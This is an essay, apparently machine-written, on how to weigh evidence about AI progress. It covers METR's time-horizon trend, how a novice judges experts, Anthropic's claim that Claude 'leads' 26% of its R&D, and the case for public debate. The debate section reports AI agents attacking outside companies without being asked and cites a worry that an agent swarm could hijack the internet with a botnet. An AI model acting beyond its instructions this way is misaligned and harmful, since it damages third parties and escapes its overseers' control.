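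Readers can also trust the individual figures too much. METR announced a horizon of more than 14 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, corrected a calculation error on 3 March, and now gives about 12. The confidence interval was far wider than this change. The METR note's author had no idea whether the true horizon of the previous model, Opus 4.5, was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and thought it mattered little whether a model beat the last record by 10% or 20%.

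### Whether the trend is still informative

Witkin argues for ignoring the chart because so much is uncertain. METR gave him no comment before his article appeared, but it has argued in print that the trend would hold even if the horizons contained large errors. If every horizon were ten times too long, the trend line would reach a given length 3.3 doublings later. That is a delay of about 23 months if horizons double every seven months, or 13 months if they double every four.

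Witkin replies that the errors are probably larger for long tasks, since an expert can't do a ten-second task much faster than anyone else but may do a ten-hour task in two hours. This is a good objection. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13.3 doublings. If METR's time estimates are right for the shortest tasks but five times too high for the longest, the range shrinks to 11 doublings. That would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to about eight and a half months, which is still very fast growth. The effect could be larger on the recent part of the line, where most of the long tasks lie.

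*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the objection by recalculating the results to include uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test with the public data whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers, which could also change the doubling time.

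Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. By his count, almost two-thirds of the tasks in METR's main collection carry some risk of this, and more accurate measurements of human completion times would not remove that risk.

A steady line on a chart may not mean steady improvement. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and o1 about 40, so much of the rise between them may have required little improvement. By the same reasoning, the later doublings were harder to achieve.

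The trend is good evidence that AI has improved quickly at self-contained software tasks, but it is less clear whether it is improving as quickly at other work. OpenAI's success rate on its two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On METR's curve with β = 1, this rise implies that the horizon doubled every four to five months, which is close to METR's own rate but much faster than the growth Naam found at the 80% level. A reader can reasonably take the chart as a sign of rapid progress without accepting that its hours describe any job.

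### Telling people a date

People may understand a forecast without believing it or acting on it. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how people respond to reading that AI could take over jobs by a particular year. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives the abstract of their *Journal of Politics* article.

A March 2024 experiment randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The predicted date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry about job loss, and gave their views on policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal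 basic income.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a university news story, reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. But according to the study's abstract, they generally did not, and the news story also reports that only the 2060 text raised worry significantly. Worry rose modestly when the researchers combined all three groups that had read a forecast. The dates made no meaningful difference to when people expected job losses, and none of the texts changed their policy views.

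Disbelief is one possible explanation. In early 2024, the year 2026 was less than three years away, and a warning that AI would soon replace nurses may have sounded absurd. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible, which would explain why the text with that date had the clearest effect, but they did not test how credible people found the forecasts. Also, a significant result for one group but not another doesn't show that the groups differ.

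People may instead have already made up their minds. *Public opinion on AI safety AIMS 2023 and 2021 summary* reports that 63% of US adults supported a ban on AI smarter than humans in 2023. The survey's median forecast for AGI was two years, and anyone who shared it would find nothing newly alarming in a date of 2026. But if many people held this view, the 2060 text should have reassured them, yet worry rose among those who read it. Fixed beliefs explain the policy answers better, since opinions about a universal basic income depend on views about tax and work that a forecast is unlikely to change.

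The treatment may also have been too weak. The three texts differed mainly in one number, the year, and people read them only once. Their shared message, that AI could replace people in many professions, was much more striking than the year, which fits the finding that reading any forecast raised worry while the date hardly mattered. The study could also have missed small effects. If the groups were equal, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, comparing two groups of that size would miss a real difference of 5 percentage points more than half the time.

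The simplest explanation for why the dates made so little difference is that the treatment was weak, though disbelief may also have contributed. A weak treatment is a less convincing explanation for the policy results, because the texts raised worry without increasing support for any measure. Menon and Zhang note that other research has also found that making a risk feel closer does not necessarily increase support for policies against it.

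In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), by contrast, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that helping Americans avoid exponential growth bias made them more supportive of distancing. Distancing directly slows the spread of a virus, so anyone who understood the growth could see what distancing was for. Retraining and basic income would not slow AI, and people who accept a forecast of job losses can still disagree about whether either would help.

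A stronger experiment would first record the date each person expects, then ask how credible they find the new one, and repeat the message over several weeks. If people didn't believe the early dates, disbelief would be the better explanation. If they accepted the dates and became more worried but kept the same policy views, the obstacle would be turning belief into action.

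## What makes a source on AI progress reliable

The people in Menon and Zhang's experiment had a few lines of text and no way to check them. Most claims about AI reach the public in much the same form. Non-experts can rarely test them, so they have to judge the source.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this problem its standard form. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. A novice, in his sense, either has no opinion on the subject or doesn't trust their own opinion enough to settle the dispute. Goldman thought novices could sometimes make a justified choice, and he listed five kinds of evidence they could use:

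- the arguments the experts give
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- how others rate them, including through degrees and other credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records.

### Goldman's evidence applied to AI

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman suggests watching the experts debate instead. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. This is weak evidence, because a practised debater can seem better informed than they are. With AI, the key data may also be secret. A professor of machine learning who can't see a company's internal results can't judge a claim about them much better than anyone else.

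Agreement among experts counts for more when they reached their views separately. Suppose an expert has an 80% chance of endorsing a claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.2, or 4. When a second expert agrees, the odds change by a further factor of

P(second endorses | first endorses, claim true) / P(second endorses | first endorses, claim false).

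Suppose an expert is four times as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. A reader who began at even odds should be 80% confident after that expert's endorsement, and 94% confident if a second, equally reliable expert checks the claim independently and agrees. An expert who repeats whatever the first one says would agree whether or not the claim is true, so the reader should remain 80% confident even if a thousand such followers agree.

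Whether sources are independent matters a great deal for AI, because dozens of articles may repeat one company's announcement and many forecasts rely on METR's data. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not always true. A follower who chose carefully whom to follow may be an exception, since that choice is some evidence that the leader is reliable, but a news site that rewrites a press release has made no such choice.

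Credentials are also a limited guide to reliability. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, yet LeCun disagrees sharply with the other two about how dangerous AI is. And researchers who are good at building AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting it.

A source's interests are often easier for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI companies have a similar interest in good results, but a company may want its models to look powerful to investors and safe to regulators, and these aims can conflict. Critics and safety groups also have readers and donors to please. Agreement within a field is weaker evidence if the whole field shares a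 bias.

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. In 2001, only someone with specialist knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will see the answer. People can check forecasts of benchmark scores in a similar way once somebody runs the test. Forecasts of AGI are harder to check, because people may still disagree about whether it has arrived.

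Some philosophers doubt that this kind of evidence is enough. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on the problem as Goldman framed it. A novice certainly doesn't always have to decide which expert is right. Someone who reads two conflicting accounts of AI progress can accept what they agree on and leave the rest open.

### Access and independence

The main sources on AI progress differ in who pays for them, what they can see and who checks their work:

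| Source | Who pays | Access | Who checks | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' announcements and system cards | The company | All its own models and data | Its staff, and sometimes outside reviewers | At the company's discretion |
| METR | Donors, while companies supply model access and usage credits | Public models, and some companies' internal models and data | Outside critics | Notes and revised figures on its website |
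| Epoch AI | Grants and commissioned work, including OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath | Mostly public models and data | Outside critics | New versions of its benchmarks and data |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK taxpayers | Public models, and some others before release | Government and outside researchers | Updated publications |
| Expert panels and prediction platforms | Largely grants | Mostly public information | Anyone, once the events are known | Revised reports and new forecasts |
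| *International AI Safety Report* | Governments, mainly the UK's | Mostly published research | Over 100 experts | New editions and interim updates |

The sources with the most information about AI progress also tend to have the most at stake, while more independent ones usually have access only to what is public. A *system card*, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks, generally deserves more weight than a launch announcement because it describes the tests in more detail and often includes failures. But the developer still decides which tests to run and what to publish.

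METR tries to get access to AI companies' models while staying independent of the companies. It takes no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and usage credits. For a report on risks in early 2026, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Any of these companies could refuse access next time, which gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with them.

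Readers can check whether this has made METR too lenient by looking for findings its partners would have disliked. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey. Anthropic still let METR examine its internal data later that year. This is good evidence of independence, though the public can't know about evaluations that companies refused to allow.

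Panels and official reviews have less access to companies' secrets, but a panel shows how widely informed people disagree, which no single expert can. The *International AI Safety Report* covers far more research than one person could read, and its many contributors make it harder for one person's view to dominate. The report is slow, though, and Transformer's *A deal not worth making* mentions that rapid progress required an early update to it. It is a better source on what the evidence shows in general than on a model released last month.

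### The claim that Claude "leads" 26% of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models "lead" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this figure as a way to show the public how quickly AI is taking on the work of building its next version.

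The figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, while at AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above and none of it at AL5.

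A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured the share of its AI R&D work that Claude leads. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Anthropic therefore designed the measure, supplied the records and made the model that did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

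These problems affect the 26% figure more than the direction of change. If the rater consistently scores a little too high, it will overstate Claude's share in both February and August, but the increase will still be partly real. Anthropic also checked whether its staff had simply moved on to new kinds of work. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, a comparison with January's tasks showed no increase in entirely new work done by people.

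But the size of the increase is hard to interpret because AL4 is a threshold. If many tasks were just below it in February, a modest improvement could have pushed them all past it by August, just as a modest improvement can make an all-or-nothing benchmark score jump.

News coverage added to the confusion. TecnoAndroid wrote that Claude did 26% of the work "in autonomia" (autonomously), although a person supervises work at AL4. Mint gave the starting point as under 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* gave it as 1% in March. All these articles relied on the same company post, so reading several of them gave a reader no additional evidence for the claim.

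The figure also doesn't show how much faster research has become. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called it the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. Suppose AI contributes to tasks that used to take 90% of researchers' time. If it halves the time those tasks take, the work as a whole takes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, and research goes 1.8 times as fast. If it saves only a fifth of the time on those tasks, the index score could be the same, but research goes only 1.2 times as fast.

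Some stages of a project may not speed up at all. A commenter discussing a post by METR researcher Thomas Kwa considered a case in which coding takes half the time and every project needs a fixed amount of other work. In that case, even instant coding would at most double output.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also published in September, found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. This is compatible with the 26% figure because the index estimates how much of the work Claude leads, while the system card assesses how much AI has sped up progress. According to thezvi, the card put that speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

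### What METR's later study adds

METR's November study provides an outside check on the speed-up. Its central estimate is that the pace doubled. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. That is just short of a doubling, so the study doesn't clearly contradict the September system card.

People at METR may draw stronger conclusions from the evidence. Thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, as saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

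Some of the most striking numbers deserve little weight. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Staff gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls, and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR also warned that its own estimate relied on easily verified tasks and could overstate the real improvement.

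The study's main weakness is still that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But according to the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended significantly on that material. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

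Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but a company with something to hide could give the same ones, and outside readers can't tell whether that is the case.

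Anthropic's interests are a good reason to want an outside check on its figures, but not to assume that the true figures are higher or lower. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a high automation figure might impress investors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for the industry to slow down, and the same figure could support his case. On the other hand, a finding of no sustained doubling could reassure people worried about safety.

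A non-expert can reasonably conclude that AI was doing much more of Anthropic's research by August than in February, and that it was probably speeding up progress. METR's central estimate of a doubling is more reliable than the company's word, though less so than a finding others can reproduce, because outsiders examined the data and, according to thezvi, had not expected a large acceleration. The evidence does not show that Claude does a quarter of the research by itself, or that other companies have sped up by the same amount.

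### Corrections as evidence

Every source that publishes many figures will get some wrong. How it handles those mistakes is one of the few signs of reliability a non-expert can observe directly.

LEAP's first report presented an expected 23% share of panellists' votes as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A forum reader found the error in November 2025 by looking up the survey question. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

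The difference can be large. Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of panellists will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% will choose it by mistake if it isn't. If she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the share she should expect is

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36, or 36%.

If she instead expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid", her probability of rapid progress is about 4%. These assumptions are illustrative, and others would give different results, so nobody can recover the experts' real probabilities from the published average.

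One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities. Another forum user, titotal, then raised the criticism with the team, and by 2 December the institute had changed the wording to match the question. titotal notes that the new wording can't correct the answers themselves, because some people probably misread the question. At least one superforecaster said he had misread it.

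The error affected one of 18 questions, and the institute had a sensible reason for asking about votes, since it can score those predictions in 2030. It also published its questions in full, which allowed an outsider to find the problem. The episode is a reason to distrust the 23% figure but slightly strengthens the case for trusting LEAP's other results.

OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks had larger consequences. In 2024, OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified by having software developers screen the problems in an older test. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models' training data included some of the benchmark's problems. It switched to SWE-bench Pro, but abandoned that too after another audit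 later that year.

Eighty-two faulty problems are about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score about 84%. In the survey described earlier, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and the actual result was 80.9%. The shortfall may have been partly due to faults in the test. A model could score above 84% by remembering the solution that a faulty test expected, or by happening to write it, so the highest scores would have been the least trustworthy.

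OpenAI deserves credit for exposing faults in SWE-bench Verified, a test it had helped to make and had used to promote its models. A company can also benefit from discrediting a benchmark on which a rival does well, so readers can't judge the audit by OpenAI's motive alone. Outsiders can inspect the problems themselves, which makes the audit more convincing than a bare announcement.

The number of corrections a source publishes can mislead readers about its reliability. A source that never publishes any may be very careful, or it may not be checking for errors. Frequent corrections are a good sign when the source explains what changed and which conclusions are affected, but a bad sign when it keeps making the same kind of mistake.

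### Whether admitting uncertainty loses trust

Organisations may hesitate to publish wide error ranges or admit doubts because they fear that people will stop believing them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, either alone or with a numerical range or a statement that the true value might be higher or lower.

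People noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figures and their source only slightly less. Most of that drop came from uncertainty expressed in words, and numerical ranges had little effect. If the same is true of AI, METR loses little trust by giving a range of 1.3 to 3 times for Anthropic's acceleration, and might lose more by writing only that its estimate is "very uncertain". The range is also more useful because it conflicts with both the claim that research has not accelerated and the claim that it has become 12 times as fast.

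The experiments dealt with facts about the present. AI forecasts are often much more uncertain, so the effect on trust could be larger. A wide range doesn't prove that a source is honest or careful, since a prediction of AGI "between 2027 and 2100" can hardly be proven wrong for decades.

### Questions for reading a claim about progress

A reader can often answer several of these questions from one article and its original source. Missing answers are a good reason not to rely on a claim yet, though they don't make it false.

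1. What did someone actually measure, and does the headline claim the same thing?
2. Who made the measurement, and what would they gain or lose from a different result?
3. Has anyone outside the organisation seen the evidence, and were they free to publish a disagreement?
4. Do other reports contain separate evidence, or do they repeat the same announcement?
5. If it compares two results, did the test, the scoring or the harness change between them?
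6. How uncertain is the figure, and what result would count against the claim?
7. How have the source's earlier claims turned out, and does it correct its mistakes openly?

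## Whether a public debate about AI progress is warranted

The public may have good reason to discuss how fast AI is advancing even if answering these questions doesn't settle it. A debate is *warranted* if the evidence available at the time justifies holding it, whatever happens later. If a town has a one-in-ten chance of flooding next year, its residents have good reason to discuss a flood wall, and a dry year wouldn't make that discussion a waste of time. A debate based on a fabricated chart isn't warranted, even if AI later advances as fast as the chart showed.

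The argument for a public debate about the pace of AI has five premises:

1. AI may have large effects, good or bad, soon enough for today's decisions to matter.
2. The people affected have a claim to a say.
3. Waiting for certainty may leave too little time to act.
4. Public debate can improve the decisions.
5. The debate costs less than being unprepared.

### Large effects, and how soon

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published the statement "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They saw "a real risk" that AI would speed up its own development until people could no longer understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, according to the text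 reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The July attack is well documented, but the 6-to-12-month estimate is one informed person's worry, and he gave no probability for it.

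The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of a method from the products built on it, people's adoption of those products, and the changes organisations must make to benefit much from them. The last steps can take decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study that found 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

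The argument in *AI as Normal Technology* is convincing about jobs and productivity, because employers have to choose AI and learn to use it. It is much weaker for cyberattacks. Hugging Face, one of the companies attacked in July, had not adopted the agents that broke into it. The paper also leaves room for large effects, since it counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies. An essay in reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like past technologies.

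Whether an effect of AI is close enough to warrant public debate depends on how long preparation takes. If a country needs ten years to rebuild its training and welfare systems, an effect 15 years away already matters. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu, a well-known sceptic about AI's contribution to productivity, thinks AI will probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. That is slow by AI companies' standards, but few governments could prepare for it in a year.

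Yann LeCun argues that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and lack a good model of the physical world. In 2023 he told the BBC that trying to make human-level AI safe at that point was like trying to make turbojets safe in 1930, before anyone had invented them. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because Frank Whittle applied for a turbojet patent in January 1930 and the first jet aircraft flew nine years later.

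Gary Marcus also doubts that language models will lead to general intelligence, mainly because they reason unreliably. But in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and two months later he urged the US Senate to create an agency to oversee AI. These views are consistent, because an unreliable system can do great harm if enough people depend on it. Language models have since improved steeply at mathematics and unfamiliar games. These gains count against anyone who expected the models to stall early, but they are little evidence for or against LeCun's doubts about the physical world.

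The premise can hold even if all of these critics are right about human-level AI, because it requires only a reasonable chance of large effects. Those could come from widespread job losses or from AI agents that are good at hacking but don't reliably stay within their instructions.

### Who should have a say

Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Political philosophers call this idea the *all-affected principle*, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should help make it. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that, taken seriously, the principle would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. A call-centre worker in Manila could lose her job because of a decision in San Francisco, but she can't vote there. The principle's breadth is a serious problem for deciding who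 should vote, but a smaller one for public debate, which people can join without being eligible to vote.

One reply is that people already have a say as customers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that users will reject AI agents that don't follow their instructions, and that companies are liable for the harm they cause. Both pressures are real, but the victims of an attack may never have been the company's customers, and a court can award damages only after the harm has happened. If the damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, few companies could pay for it.

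People also have a say as voters. President Donald Trump thinks AI needs no guardrail beyond "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to a post of his quoted in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). An elected president does have more right than a company to decide for a country, but voters can hardly hold a president to account for AI policy if they have never heard the alternatives argued.

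A harder objection to public debate is that most people can't judge technical claims, such as whether a model's time horizon is 12 hours or 16. But many of the decisions depend on values as well as facts, including how to weigh faster medical research against a higher risk of disaster, and who should pay when AI replaces workers. Expertise in machine learning doesn't qualify anyone to make those choices for everybody else. The case for public debate is also only that people should have a say, which is much less than a veto.

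### Deciding before the effects are known

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called *Collingridge's dilemma*, a problem with controlling any new technology. Early on, a society can change the technology easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built their businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

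Collingridge's argument seems to favour early debate, but it also gives a reason to doubt that early debate will be useful. His example was a British royal commission on motor cars in the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from unmade roads. A public debate about AI could easily focus on a problem that later proves just as minor.

Amodei similarly thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the best time to act is after AI has become capable enough for its faults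 to show and before those faults become catastrophic, though nobody knows how long that period will last.

Laws take time as well. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. The European Commission, for example, proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force 40 months later, in August 2024. A quantity that doubles every four months grows about a thousandfold in that time. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for models of its kind.

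The Act's history also supports waiting, since it was drafted in 2021 and was out of date before it passed. Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A government can drop a requirement to report AI incidents if it proves useless, but a country that bans a whole line of research may lose the people and companies that know how to do it. Debate is even easier to correct, because the participants can change their minds. Waiting for certainty may also mean waiting indefinitely, since experts still disagree about how to interpret past progress.

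### Whether debate improves decisions

Researchers have tried several ways of getting considered opinions from ordinary people. In a *citizens' assembly*, a randomly selected group hears from experts, discusses the issue over several days and makes recommendations. In a *deliberative poll*, researchers survey a random sample, give people balanced information and time to discuss it in small groups, and then survey them again to see whether their views have changed.

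Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab used the second method in 2023 with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After thinking about the question, most participants in each country accepted that a chatbot could use a person's past conversations to improve its answers, as long as it told the person. A company could act on that conditional answer. But Meta paid for the exercise, and participants discussed how chatbots should behave. They were not asked whether Meta should develop AI faster or slower.

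Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, when it chaired meetings of EU governments. Sixty randomly selected people met over three weekends and presented recommendations for European policy. The panel shows that ordinary people can produce proposals on a technical subject, but not that policies were better as a result, which is much harder to measure.

An experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023 came closer to measuring results. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories and was about as good at language and mathematics. This is encouraging, though the participants voted on short statements online and did not deliberate together. A rule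 for a chatbot is also much easier to test than a policy on the pace of AI.

In Ireland, deliberation by a citizens' assembly led to a national decision on abortion, a subject politicians had avoided for decades. The assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters approved the change by about two to one the next year.

An open debate can misrepresent public opinion when the people who care enough to take part differ from everyone else. In 2003 the British government sponsored *GM Nation?*, a national discussion of genetically modified crops. Around 37,000 people returned questionnaires, most of them hostile to the crops. Nick Pidgeon and colleagues compared these answers with a representative survey and found that the wider public was more ambivalent.

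Debate on AI in autumn 2026 often looked more like *GM Nation?* than the Irish assembly. Trump called warnings that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'*, and some critics dismissed Amodei's essay as advertising. The evidence therefore supports the limited claim that well-organised deliberation can produce sensible and usable advice about AI, but an argument on social media may not.

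### What the debate costs

Warnings about powerful AI can benefit the companies that build it. An essay in Undark from the early years of chatbots asks why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" and answers, in part, that talking about a hypothetical catastrophe requires less sacrifice from a company than dealing with the harm its products already do. By 2026 there were new reasons for suspicion. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists several readings of Amodei's essay, including that it was a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's public share sale, which took place in November. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, told AI leaders to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", arguing that a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge liability claims.

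These are good reasons not to take the companies' word for it, but not to drop the subject, because a company can profit from a warning that is true. Sacks also wrote, "I don't see what you see in the lab", which is an argument for letting more outsiders see. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. By December, thezvi judged in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies had let evaluators in but had not fully kept the promise, partly to protect their intellectual property.

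Exaggeration can also reduce public trust. In July 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. After 50 attempts, it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a later version to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Interest in neural networks faded after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not do some very basic tasks.

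In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government's research council that AI had fallen far short of the impact its supporters had promised, and he defended this view against three leading researchers in a televised debate at the Royal Institution. AI funding then fell sharply at most British universities. A decade later the government began spending heavily on advanced computing again, including AI, so the debate may have contributed to a cut that Britain came to regret.

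Both cases involved promises, and researchers lost the most. A closer parallel to today's warnings is OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to hold back the full version of GPT-2, a language model, in case people misused it. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers mocked the original warning, and it remains a standard example of crying wolf, but governments still took later warnings seriously. It is also hard to tell whether a warning was wrong when no harm follows, because people may have avoided the harm by preparing for it.

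Talk of AI catastrophe does not seem to distract people from harm that AI is already doing, such as discrimination and misinformation, although that is the most common complaint. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in all according to *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

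This is good evidence about what people worry about after reading a few headlines, but weaker evidence about politics, where time and money are limited. A survey respondent can be very worried about both bias and extinction, but a legislative committee that spends its only free afternoon on extinction has no time left for bias. Fabrizio Gilardi argues in an account by the University of Zurich that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Some measures address both concerns. For example, a law requiring companies to report serious incidents would cover a biased hiring system as well as an escaped AI agent.

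### How likely is likely enough

Suppose that large effects would cost an unprepared society 20 times as much as holding the debate, and that the debate would prevent the whole of that cost. If *p* is the probability of the effects, the debate is worth its cost when

*p* × 20 > 1,

which means when *p* is above 1/20, or 5%. Nobody needs to think the effects are likely.

The assumption that debate would prevent the whole cost is far too generous. Debate prevents nothing unless it leads somebody to act, and in Menon and Zhang's experiment, reading a forecast raised worry slightly without changing anyone's policy views. If debate prevents only a fraction *e* of the cost, and being unprepared costs *U* times as much as debating, the threshold becomes

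*p* > 1 / (*e* × *U*).

| Cost of being unprepared, relative to debate | Share of it that debate prevents | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | All | 5% |
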